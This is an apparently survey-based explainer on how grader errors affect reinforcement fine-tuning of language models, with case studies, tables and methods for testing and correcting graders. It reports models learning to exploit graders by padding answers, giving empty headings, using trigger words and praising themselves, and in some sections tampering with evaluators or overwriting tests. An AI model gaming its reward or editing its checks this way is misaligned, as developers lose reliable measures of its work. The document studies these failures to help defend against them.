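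Marking errors harm some models more than others. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also describe, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when the grader reversed its marks on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when the marks were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the grader reversed 30% of its marks, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate (J = 0.4). Random changes to Llama's weights may have disrupted it before the useful changes could add up, but the survey doesn't identify a cause.

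Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, which is more tolerant of marking errors, and most of the tasks were mathematical. A developer training another model for legal or medical work can't assume that it will tolerate the same error rates.

Gupta and Joshi also report that graders with accuracy of 81% or less made one model worse than it had been before training, while graders with accuracy of 92% or more improved it. The same grader could have the opposite effect on a different model, so these figures aren't reliable as general thresholds.

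### Can meaningless rewards improve a model?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards that didn't depend on whether its answers were right. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Under the simple theory, the random rewards should have taught the model nothing, because J is zero.

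Llama and OLMo2 models trained the same way improved only slightly or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition. In other experiments with random marks, the Qwen2.5-3B model that Rad and colleagues trained on Python problems gained just 0.6 points at a J of zero, and Lv and colleagues saw no learning when the grader reversed its marks on half of the questions.

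Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping was responsible. If clipping limits each change in a token's probability to 20%, a token at 0.9 never reaches its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1, but a token at 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012. Clipping still limits how far both probabilities can fall in one step. Random updates therefore don't cancel out exactly, and they tend to strengthen what the model already does most often.

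Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through math problems in a style resembling computer code. If this style leads to more right answers, strengthening it would raise accuracy even though the reward contained no information about math. A model with less useful habits wouldn't benefit in the same way.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems during its original training. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards might then have helped the Qwen model recall answers it had memorized. On a new test that it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

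Contamination probably explains part of the result, but may not explain all of it. Later work cited in the survey found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family too. That work also calculated that the bias from clipping was too small to account for the improvement, and proposed that stronger models benefit more. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes random rewards with clipping as mainly changing how widely a model spreads its probability among possible answers. A strong model might gain from concentrating on its most probable answer, because that answer is often right.

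*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) argues more broadly that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has, provided that the prompt gives it enough information to use them. The researchers trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same sampled answers with the same random rewards, and one version changed more than the other. When they replaced the mathematics problems with strings of random tokens, the effect of training depended on whether the random text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

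Random reference answers, which are easy to confuse with random rewards, can be very harmful. Zhu and Kang gave each mathematics problem an arbitrary whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its reference. Training on these references left Qwen2.5-Math-7B between 6.7 and 27.8 points worse than before. An arbitrary reference rewards only the rare answer that happens to match it, whereas a coin toss rewards about half of all answers regardless of their content. GRPO gives a single rewarded answer in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.87, so a few accidental matches can have a large influence, which may explain the drop.

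Gupta and Joshi warn that contamination casts doubt on every result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 or AIME 2024, because a model that has memorized the answers may seem to tolerate a bad grader. Zhu and Kang reduced this risk by including AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, two sets of competition problems that appeared after the model's last update.

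## How do models learn to exploit a grader?

When the grader scores an answer too highly, training makes the model more likely to give that answer. If the overrated answers share a feature that is easy to repeat, such as a stock phrase or a long list, the model produces more answers with that feature, and the grader overrates those too. Answers that were rare at first can then become the model's usual ones. This can happen without the model knowing that a grader exists or intending to deceive it.

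### How a rare mistake becomes a habit

Suppose a grader accepts every answer that opens with a certain phrase, right or wrong, and the model opens 1% of its answers that way. On a hard question, the model gives seven wrong answers without the phrase and one answer with it, and the grader accepts only the last of these. Under GRPO, the accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the other seven gets −0.38.

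On an easy question, the grader might accept the phrase and six of the seven ordinary answers. The phrase then gets an advantage of only 0.38, though it never gets a negative one, as ordinary answers do whenever they fail. The phrase therefore gains most on questions the model can't yet answer. This fits Gupta and Joshi's experiments, in which a model that could tamper with its own evaluator learned to do so most readily when honest rewards were scarce.

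The habit can spread slowly at first and then fast. If each training step raises the odds of using the phrase by 5%, its share of answers grows from 1% to about 10% after 50 steps, 57% after 100 and 94% after 150. A developer who reads 20 answers at the start has an 82% chance of seeing none that use it.

Suppose a grader accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and at first this gives it a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the phrase works every time, the model can learn to use it, and the false-positive rate can climb to nearly 100% although the grader hasn't changed. A grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers at random makes far more mistakes at the start, but training can tolerate many of them because they have nothing in common for the model to learn.

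Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems. With accurate grading, the trained model solved 85.6% of the problems on its first attempt. When the grader also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the figure fell to 0.6%. When the trigger for accepting wrong answers was instead the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model didn't learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger before training, multiplied by the advantage the trigger brought.

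Whether a model learns an exploit also depends on chance, because it has to happen to produce the trigger before training can reinforce it. In another experiment in the survey, ten runs on mathematics problems differed only in their random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers, within about 170 steps. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe.

### OpenAI's clinical experiment

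OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), published soon after the company opened RFT to outside developers, gives a worked example of a model exploiting a grader that had looked sensible. The model, o4-mini, read a short description of a patient and answered a question about the case. OpenAI prompted it to reply with exactly one phrase and no explanation. The 100 training questions and 100 test questions came from a public medical dataset, whose reference answers OpenAI trusted.

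The first grader compared the answer's text with the reference, giving a weight of 0.85 to the similarity between their words and 0.15 to an exact match. Before training, o4-mini averaged about 0.58 on the training questions. Because the two terms share many letters, the answer "hypopituitarism" scored 0.48 when the reference was "pituitary adenoma", a different condition. The reward stagnated during training, and OpenAI concluded that the score carried too little information for the model to learn from.

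OpenAI then switched to GPT-4.1 as a grader model, with a rubric that added up points. An answer earned 0.15 for matching the reference exactly, 0.35 for being a clinical synonym, 0.35 for belonging to the same family of diseases and 0.15 for sharing part of a term. A completely unrelated answer lost 0.10.

The scores soon rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the answers didn't become more accurate. The model had learned to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and treatment plans. When the reference answer was "aspirin", the model recommended a chewable tablet, gave the dose and added nitroglycerin.

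The rubric explains much of this. A longer answer has more chances to match something in the reference, and the rubric deducted nothing for extra material. GPT-4.1 also received only the reference and the answer, not the task, which called for a single phrase. OpenAI had tested the grader on answers from the untrained model, using o3 in place of medical experts. Those answers were probably mostly short, so the test would have shown little about how the grader scored padded answers.

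For the next version, OpenAI used some of the padded answers to redesign the prompt. GPT-4.1 now placed each answer in one of six clinical categories, worth 1 for the same concept, 0.85 for a harmless difference, 0.45 for the wrong subtype of the right disease, 0.30, 0.10 or 0. Unless the answer was unrelated, the score was:

*score = 0.9 × clinical similarity + 0.1 × text similarity − penalty*

The penalty was 0.05 for leaving out an important word such as "acute" or "left". The text similarity depended on how many single-character changes would turn one text into the other, so padding an answer now lowered its similarity. A language model can only estimate this similarity, and the prompt's examples contain errors. They list the similarity of "valproate" and "valproic acid" as 0.82, but counting the changes gives 0.54. With a weight of 0.1, that error shifts the score by less than 0.03.

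After training with this grader, OpenAI ran each model three times on the test questions and used the same grader to score the answers.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, untrained | 0.675 | 0.676 | 0.649 | 0.667 |
| o3, untrained | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.714 | 0.678 |
| o4-mini, fine-tuned | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.719 |

The five-point gain is plausible but uncertain. It comes from 100 questions, and o3's score varied by more than five points between runs. The grader used to train the model also measured its progress, so any remaining weakness in the grader could have inflated the gain. OpenAI noticed that some wordiness had returned.

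OpenAI also published a chart of the scores, which it took as a sign of stronger medical reasoning. Judging by the chart's bars, the fine-tuned model averaged roughly 0.57 and the untrained one roughly 0.60. Those figures don't match the new grader's scores and appear to come from the first grader, which used text matching. If so, training raised the model's score under the new grader but lowered it under the first. Text matching is a poor way to assess medical answers, so the lower score doesn't show that the gain was false, but only marks from medical experts could settle whether training helped.

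### Graders that accept empty answers

In OpenAI's experiment, the padded answers still contained some medical information. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the answers lost all content. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on general reasoning questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the grader. The grader had the reference answer for every question and only had to check whether the model's answer matched it.

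During the training run, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained model's answers were the same short heading with nothing after it. The grader marked about 90% of the model's answers as correct.

The researchers then tested a range of graders on ten such answers: punctuation marks, a blank space, and phrases that only announce a solution. They used five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to general knowledge. For eight of the graders, the table shows how often they accepted these answers on average, and the highest rate for any one answer on any one question set.

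| Grader | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained to grade | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM 7B, the researchers' remedy | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem. Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on 500 normal answers agreed closely with human markers' verdicts (kappa 0.88). The model failed only on answers that training can produce but a normal test set doesn't contain.

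Bigger graders weren't safer either, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted five times as many empty answers as Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large model tends to solve the problem itself and then compare the reference with its own solution instead of the answer it is supposed to grade. Removing the question from the prompt gives this idea some support. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a grader often needs the question to judge whether two answers are equivalent.

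Having the grader reason first and take a majority vote over five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

To remedy this, the researchers trained a grader on examples of the fault. They took 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually just introduces the problem, and labelled all of these sentences as incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these and 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The resulting grader rejected nearly all the empty answers, although none of the ten had appeared in its training data, and its agreement with human markers was 0.90. But Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested this remedy in a training run, where a model might find a different weakness.

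### When rubric scores rise and quality falls

Researchers first studied this problem with reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against one reward model and used another, the "gold" model, as the measure of true quality. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that optimizing against the first model beyond a certain point lowers the gold model's score. This effect is called over-optimization, and because of it, more training against an imperfect score can make a model worse.

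The same rise and fall occurs with grader models that use rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, checked the results with the same rubrics.

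Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so by the end most of the apparent new progress was false. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

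Scores on HealthBench, which wasn't part of the training, followed a similar pattern. The model with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of what it had gained. The model with the strong grader reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

The weak grader made ordinary mistakes. It passed answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims that the answer implied but didn't make, or accepted anything on the right topic. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many. Training increased the number of answers that caused these mistakes but didn't lead to new kinds.

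A better grader can't correct a rubric that measures the wrong things. The researchers compared the untrained medical model with the one trained with the strong grader. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

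About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or other faults. Under such a rubric, adding a wrong or irrelevant fact usually doesn't lower the score. Weighted sums also let an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that training pushes a model toward answers like these.

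The 78.4% figure needs some caution because the panel, when judging without a rubric, was told to mark down padding and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with mistakes. Those are the faults that training had encouraged. The judges were also language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once. The result is good evidence that the rubrics left out things that matter, but doctors or patients might not prefer the untrained model as often.

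Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the cause easier to isolate by building a known flaw into the grader. They treat a grader's score as a sum:

*score = true quality + bias + noise*

A model is hacking its grader when the part of its score that comes from the grader's bias grows while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. In practice nobody can observe the two parts separately, so the researchers added a bias of their own. One grader model scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, a fixed format or praise for itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, rewarding one feature at a time.

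The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table shows its scores afterwards on a separate test in each field.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Fixed format | 27.3 | Not exploited |
| Blessings | Not exploited | 43.2 |

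Every model that exploited a bonus did worse than the one trained without it, and four of the six did worse than the untrained model.

Exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It tended to begin sooner when good answers already had the feature more often than bad ones, because training then encouraged the feature along with the good answers. Models began to exploit the bonus for particular words after 116 steps on instruction following, where the words were slightly more common in good answers, but only after 460 steps on health questions, where they were more common in bad answers. Researchers can't yet predict when exploitation will begin. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors the largest gap in the field.

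### Signs that a model is exploiting its grader

The most direct sign that a model is exploiting its grader is a growing gap between the grader's scores and an independent judgement of the same answers. Experts provide the best judgement, but *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a cheaper substitute, a stronger model from a different family than the training grader. Every 20 steps, both graders score answers to a separate set of questions. The researchers track the difference in average score and the share of criteria that the training grader accepts but the stronger model rejects.

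A constant gap between the two graders' scores may only mean that one is stricter, but a gap that widens as the training score climbs is much more worrying. The outside grader can also be wrong. In a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, grader models that reason seemed at first to be harder to hack than others, but the stronger model checking the trained model's answers had also overrated them. Several of Wang and colleagues' damaged models scored about as well as before on Arena-Hard, a general test marked by a language model. They suspect that the marker rewarded the same features as the faulty grader.

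Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign of exploitation that doesn't require a second grader. They put the rubric in the prompt of the model being trained, collected ten answers per question, and measured the probability the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write answers that meet the rubric. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training grader's scores kept rising almost to the end. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities.

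In a combined grader, one component's score may rise while the others barely change. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things an answer should contain, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for faults it should avoid. The total still went up because the first group had most of the weight. This pattern isn't always a bad sign, since a component already near its maximum has little room to rise.

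Sudden changes in length or format are easy to spot. Zhao and colleagues' model nearly stopped writing, while OpenAI's padded its answers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak grader and 2.8 times with the strong one, although the HealthBench score of the model trained with the strong grader held up. Length alone shows that the model's behavior has changed, but a person has to read some answers to find out why. In OpenAI's final clinical run, the fine-tuned model used an average of 1,820 reasoning tokens, up from 424. This could reflect more careful work on each case, as OpenAI believes, and isn't by itself evidence of hacking.

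### Are rule-based graders safer?

Many researchers think rule-based rewards are harder to exploit than grader models, and DeepSeek chose them for its R1 reasoning model partly for that reason. A rule that compares answers with a reference will never accept a punctuation mark when the reference answer is 400. Such rules mostly err by rejecting right answers, which slows learning but doesn't reward the model for wrong ones. When Huang and colleagues trained a model using a grader model they had fine-tuned to judge answers, the reward began to diverge from a trusted check after about 450 steps. This didn't happen with the rule-based checker, though its mistaken rejections limited how much the model improved.

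But a rule-based checker tests only what its author specified. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which the model had to find a general rule that explained a set of labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the answer gave the right labels, so a model could pass by listing them without finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker's score and the true score diverged from about step 250, much as they do with grader models.

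Models also learn to work around rules that reject correct answers. When one checker rejected correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. Those answers were correct, but most people who wanted English answers would have found them useless.

Rules are least safe when the model can change the program that applies them. In one coding experiment in the survey, Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, learned to tamper with its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and properly solved only 1.2% of the problems. In another, two of eight models learned to overwrite the tests.

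Yet many gaps in rules do little harm. The weak tests in the Python exercises described earlier accepted some wrong programs, but their share didn't grow over 800 training steps.

The choice between a rule and a grader model therefore depends on which errors the model being trained can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi argue that a rule's error of rejecting right answers is fairly harmless, while a grader model's error of accepting wrong ones is dangerous only if the trained model can trigger it. In mathematics, rule-based checkers reject about one right answer in ten, so there is little reason to take that risk. A grader model may be worth the risk on the science questions where rule-based checkers rejected about half of the right answers.

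## How can a grader be tested and corrected?

Developers test a grader by comparing its scores with marks from a more reliable source, usually experts, on the same answers. They can do most of this before training, but some has to wait because the model being trained will later write answers unlike any in the test set.

### Before training

Before testing the grader, the developer should confirm that the experts agree with each other. If they don't, OpenAI suggests revising or reframing the task. Doctors who can't agree on the most likely diagnosis, for instance, might still agree on which test to order next.

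The developer then builds a test set of questions, answers from models and experts, and the grade each answer deserves. The set needs poor and middling answers as well as good ones, since a grader that accepts everything would pass a test with only good answers.

OpenAI recommends checking that a grader that gives partial credit ranks answers in the same order as the experts. Suppose the experts prefer answer A to B and B to C. A grader that scores them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 is harsh but passes. One that scores them 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 fails, and training on its scores would teach the model to prefer B to A. The three answers should be to the same question, since GRPO only compares answers to the same question.

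For a pass/fail grader, the developer can count errors instead. Suppose experts have labelled 50 answers, and the grader marks them as follows.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The false-positive rate is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%, and the false-negative rate is 3 ÷ 30, or 10%. J, which measures how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones, is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7.

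Fifty answers give only rough estimates of a grader's error rates. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42% for the false-positive rate and from 3% to 26% for the false-negative rate. That puts J between about 0.4 and 0.8, which is enough to rule out a useless grader but not to tell a good one from a mediocre one. Even if the grader had rejected all 20 wrong answers, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Measuring a rate of 20% to within five points takes about 250 wrong answers.

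Research teams vary widely in how much they test their graders. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders with the majority verdict of their three-model panel, using answers to 2,000 training prompts. The strong grader they chose agreed with the panel 92% of the time, while the weak one, whose errors grew during training, agreed 76% to 82% of the time. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a choice among five candidates based on 40 medical answers. The winner, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had an average correlation of 0.714 with the reference judgments and scored higher than two models more than three times its size. If each answer counts once, a single correlation of that size has a confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.84, so the runner-up may have been just as good.

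OpenAI advises adding every failure to the test set as it turns up. Developers can also write some failures themselves, such as an empty answer or a correct answer padded with irrelevant facts. These belong in a separate list, because they would distort the error rates for ordinary answers. After each change to the grader's prompt, the developer should rerun the whole set, since a fix for one answer can break another. Keeping some labelled answers back until the end also helps, because otherwise the developer may adjust the prompt until it merely fits those 50 answers.

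Repairing faulty references and tests is often cheaper than working around them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of Python exercises in which checking 16 sampled programs per exercise predicted where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of these false positives. In another study, an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

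### During training

At each validation step, OpenAI's platform stores the questions, the model's answers and the grader's scores, so a developer can follow one question through the whole run. The highest-scoring answers are a good place to start, because any that exploit the grader should be among them. Some answers that scored 0 are also worth reading, in case the grader rejected correct ones.

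Developers need to watch scores and error counts separately, as OpenAI's sample log shows. The job has only one grader, and its average score on the training answers is 0.447, but the overall average reward is 0.422. The grader scored 501 answers, while another average in the log implies that the model wrote 510. Counting each of the nine ungraded answers as −1 would account exactly for the difference between the two averages. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, and a developer who watched only the error counts would have missed it because they are all zero.

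The same log shows how many tokens grading uses. In one step's 501 calls, the grader model processed 120,741 prompt tokens, or 241 per call, and generated about 69,000. At that rate, the job's 20 steps would use roughly 2.4 million prompt tokens and 1.4 million generated tokens. A 2,000-token rubric would raise the prompt tokens to about a million per step. Checking four criteria in separate calls would take about 2,000 calls per step.

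Each grader call took 2.7 seconds on average. The calls would have taken 22 minutes one after another, but OpenAI runs them in parallel, and the whole step took 12 minutes. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* gives a rate of $100 an hour, so a step of that length costs up to $20 and the job about $400, before any charge for the grader's tokens. Testing the grader is cheap by comparison, because running a 50-answer test set ten times takes about as many grader calls as one training step.

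Choosing the best version of the model requires a judgement that wasn't part of the reward. OpenAI's platform decides which checkpoints (saved versions of the model) to keep based on their validation rewards, which come from the training grader. In an experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of test answers that the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4% during training, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened in all five runs, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would have selected one of the least accurate.

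On OpenAI's service, a developer can pause a job to get a checkpoint, test it, and resume. Experts can mark a sample of its answers without knowing which checkpoint produced them. If that costs too much, a strong model from another family can mark them instead, though it may share some of the grader's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring the grader's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, which means labelling a second batch.

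### Correcting the arithmetic

A developer who knows how often a grader errs can adjust the training procedure to account for the errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes two corrections for graders that return 1 or 0. As before, *a* is the false-positive rate and *b* is the false-negative rate.

The backward correction estimates the true reward from the observed one:

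*corrected reward = (reward − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)*

If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1 ÷ 0.7, or −0.14. A right answer has an 80% chance of being accepted and a 20% chance of being rejected, so its average reward is 1. A wrong answer's average reward is 0. These are the rewards a perfect grader would give.

This method needs both error rates, and the false-positive rate is often hard to estimate. It also divides by J, so it magnifies chance errors when J is small. If both rates are 0.4, an accepted answer gets 3 and a rejected one gets −2.

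The forward correction needs only *b*. It leaves the reward alone and replaces the advantage. Accepted answers get *b* and rejected ones get *b* − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. The averages are:

*right answer: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0*

*wrong answer: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.7*

Training then makes wrong answers less likely and, on average, neither reinforces nor discourages right ones directly. Right answers still become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

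Neither correction has any effect if a developer feeds the new numbers into ordinary GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. The backward correction changes the rewards to 1.29 and −0.14, but GRPO turns these into the same advantages. The researchers therefore don't divide by the standard deviation, and in the forward version they don't subtract the mean either.

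That makes their results harder to interpret. In the simple theory, random errors don't change the direction of training as long as J is positive, and both corrections only shift or rescale the rewards. Some of the benefit may therefore come from dropping GRPO's normalization rather than from knowing the error rates. The forward correction worked about equally well when the researchers set *b* between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of at the true 0.2, which fits this explanation. The backward correction did worse when they overestimated the rates.

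Both corrections produced large gains when the errors were artificial. In the experiment where errors depended on an answer's format, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 17.6% after uncorrected training, below its starting point, compared with 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. Both corrections also prevented the drop in Llama-3.2-3B's score on school science questions, which stayed at about 74%.

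### Appealing against rejections

In practice, developers don't know *b*, so the researchers estimated it with an appeals step. A rule-based checker grades every answer, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecks a random 10% of the rejected ones. If the model judges an answer to be right, that answer earns the reward.

Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. Sixty of the rejections go to appeal, and the model overturns six. Scaling up by ten suggests that 60 of the 600 were right, so the estimate is:

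*b = 60 ÷ (60 + 400) = 13%*

To reduce random variation, each step's working estimate gives 90% weight to the previous working estimate and 10% to the new estimate. The method assumes that the checker never accepts wrong answers, which is nearly true in mathematics. It also assumes that the second model is right when it overturns a verdict. If that model is too lenient, the estimate of *b* will be too high.

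The table shows the average accuracy on six mathematics tests after training with each kind of reward.

| Model | Before training | Rule | Language model | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
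| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The full method beat the plain rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points on all four models, far less than the gains with artificial errors. But when the models had eight attempts at each problem, it beat the rule for only two of the four. The method needed few appeals, about 8,000 in the whole run for the smallest Qwen model.

Appeals without the correction did worse than the plain rule for three of the models. This is odd, since appeals should only have rescued right answers. One possible reason is that rechecking a tenth of the rejections leaves most right answers to a hard question with a score of 0, while any wrong answer that the second model accepts gets a large advantage. *TinyV*, the study that introduced the second model, rechecked every rejection and improved on the plain rule. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking them all made each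 training step only 6% longer. A 10% sample may be large enough to estimate an error rate but too small to correct the rewards.

These methods correct errors that are random or behave roughly as if they were. In Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong reference answers, the forward correction failed even when given the true error rates, and only rechecking the references helped. Nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the model can learn to trigger.

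### Combining and retraining graders

The appeals step is one way to combine graders. A strict grader that uses little compute goes first, and a more flexible one rechecks the answers it rejects. Huang and colleagues used a similar combination, which scored 2.3 points higher than the rule alone but lengthened training by 25.7%, according to Gupta and Joshi.

*VeriGate* (2026) also uses two graders but uses the second less often. The main grader checks the final answer. When every answer to a question fails, its scores give the model nothing to learn from, so a process reward model scores the individual steps. When the process reward model was used alone, its scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers barely moved, and Gupta and Joshi report that one small model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 71% to 31%. Combining the graders kept the model from exploiting the process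 reward model in this way. However, on the hard questions used for this comparison, the share of correct answers stayed close to zero with either method, so the result is better evidence that the combination is safe than that it helps the model learn.

Several grader models can also vote on each answer. If three graders each accept 20% of wrong answers and err independently, the majority accepts 10.4%. But graders tend to make the same mistakes. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that votes from nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. More complex ways of combining verdicts have helped in some tests, but no one has tried them in training.

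A developer can also retrain the grader on wrong answers it has accepted. In a 2026 experiment, Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that made a grader model accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the grader to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained grader prevented all eight collapses seen with the original. But a new search found other strings that made the retrained graders accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.

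That suggests repeating the process as the model changes, but there is little evidence for retraining a grader during a run. The best support for it is the step-by-step verifier mentioned earlier, which lost accuracy when its developers didn't update it. Another experiment instead replaced the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. Where progress would otherwise have stalled permanently, using the perfect grader every ten steps meant it was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the model kept using the phrase that fooled the faulty grader. If a grader needs correcting that often, it is probably better to stop the run and fix it.

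Changing a grader also means that later rewards can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A drop may mean only that the new grader is stricter, so the developer needs to rescore some earlier answers with it before comparing training before and after the change.

### Graded or pass/fail scores?

OpenAI tells developers to use scores that rise gradually as answers improve. Much research uses only 0 and 1, partly because partial credit gives a model more ways to earn points without solving the task. Evidence supports both approaches, but it comes from different situations.

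Partial credit is most valuable when full success is rare. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that a pass/fail reward gave points to 21 of 6,000 answers. An answer that met 92% of the rubric got the same 0 as a useless one. Each question had a group of six answers, so the model could have learned from at most 21 of the 1,000 groups. Two versions of the reward with partial credit gave points to 62% of answers.

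*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a model to write explanations whose quality a program could measure exactly. A reward for the outcome alone gave no signal in 137 of 150 steps, and the quality score fell from 0.731 to 0.714. Rewarding the quality score directly raised it to an average of 0.871 over two runs. The two rewards measured different things, so the gap isn't due to partial credit alone.

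When the model already succeeds fairly often, the choice between an exact-match reward and a graded one may hardly matter. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions, once with exact matching as the reward and once with a graded F1 score. The two versions averaged 48.0 and 48.2 on five sets of questions when judged by exact matching.

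A graded score can also do harm if a model can earn points more easily than it can succeed at the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent rewarded only for the F1 overlap between its answer and the reference. The graded reward fixed the problem of tied scores, but the agent began making far too many tool calls, and training collapsed. The reward did not depend on whether the agent based its answer on what it found or limited its searches.

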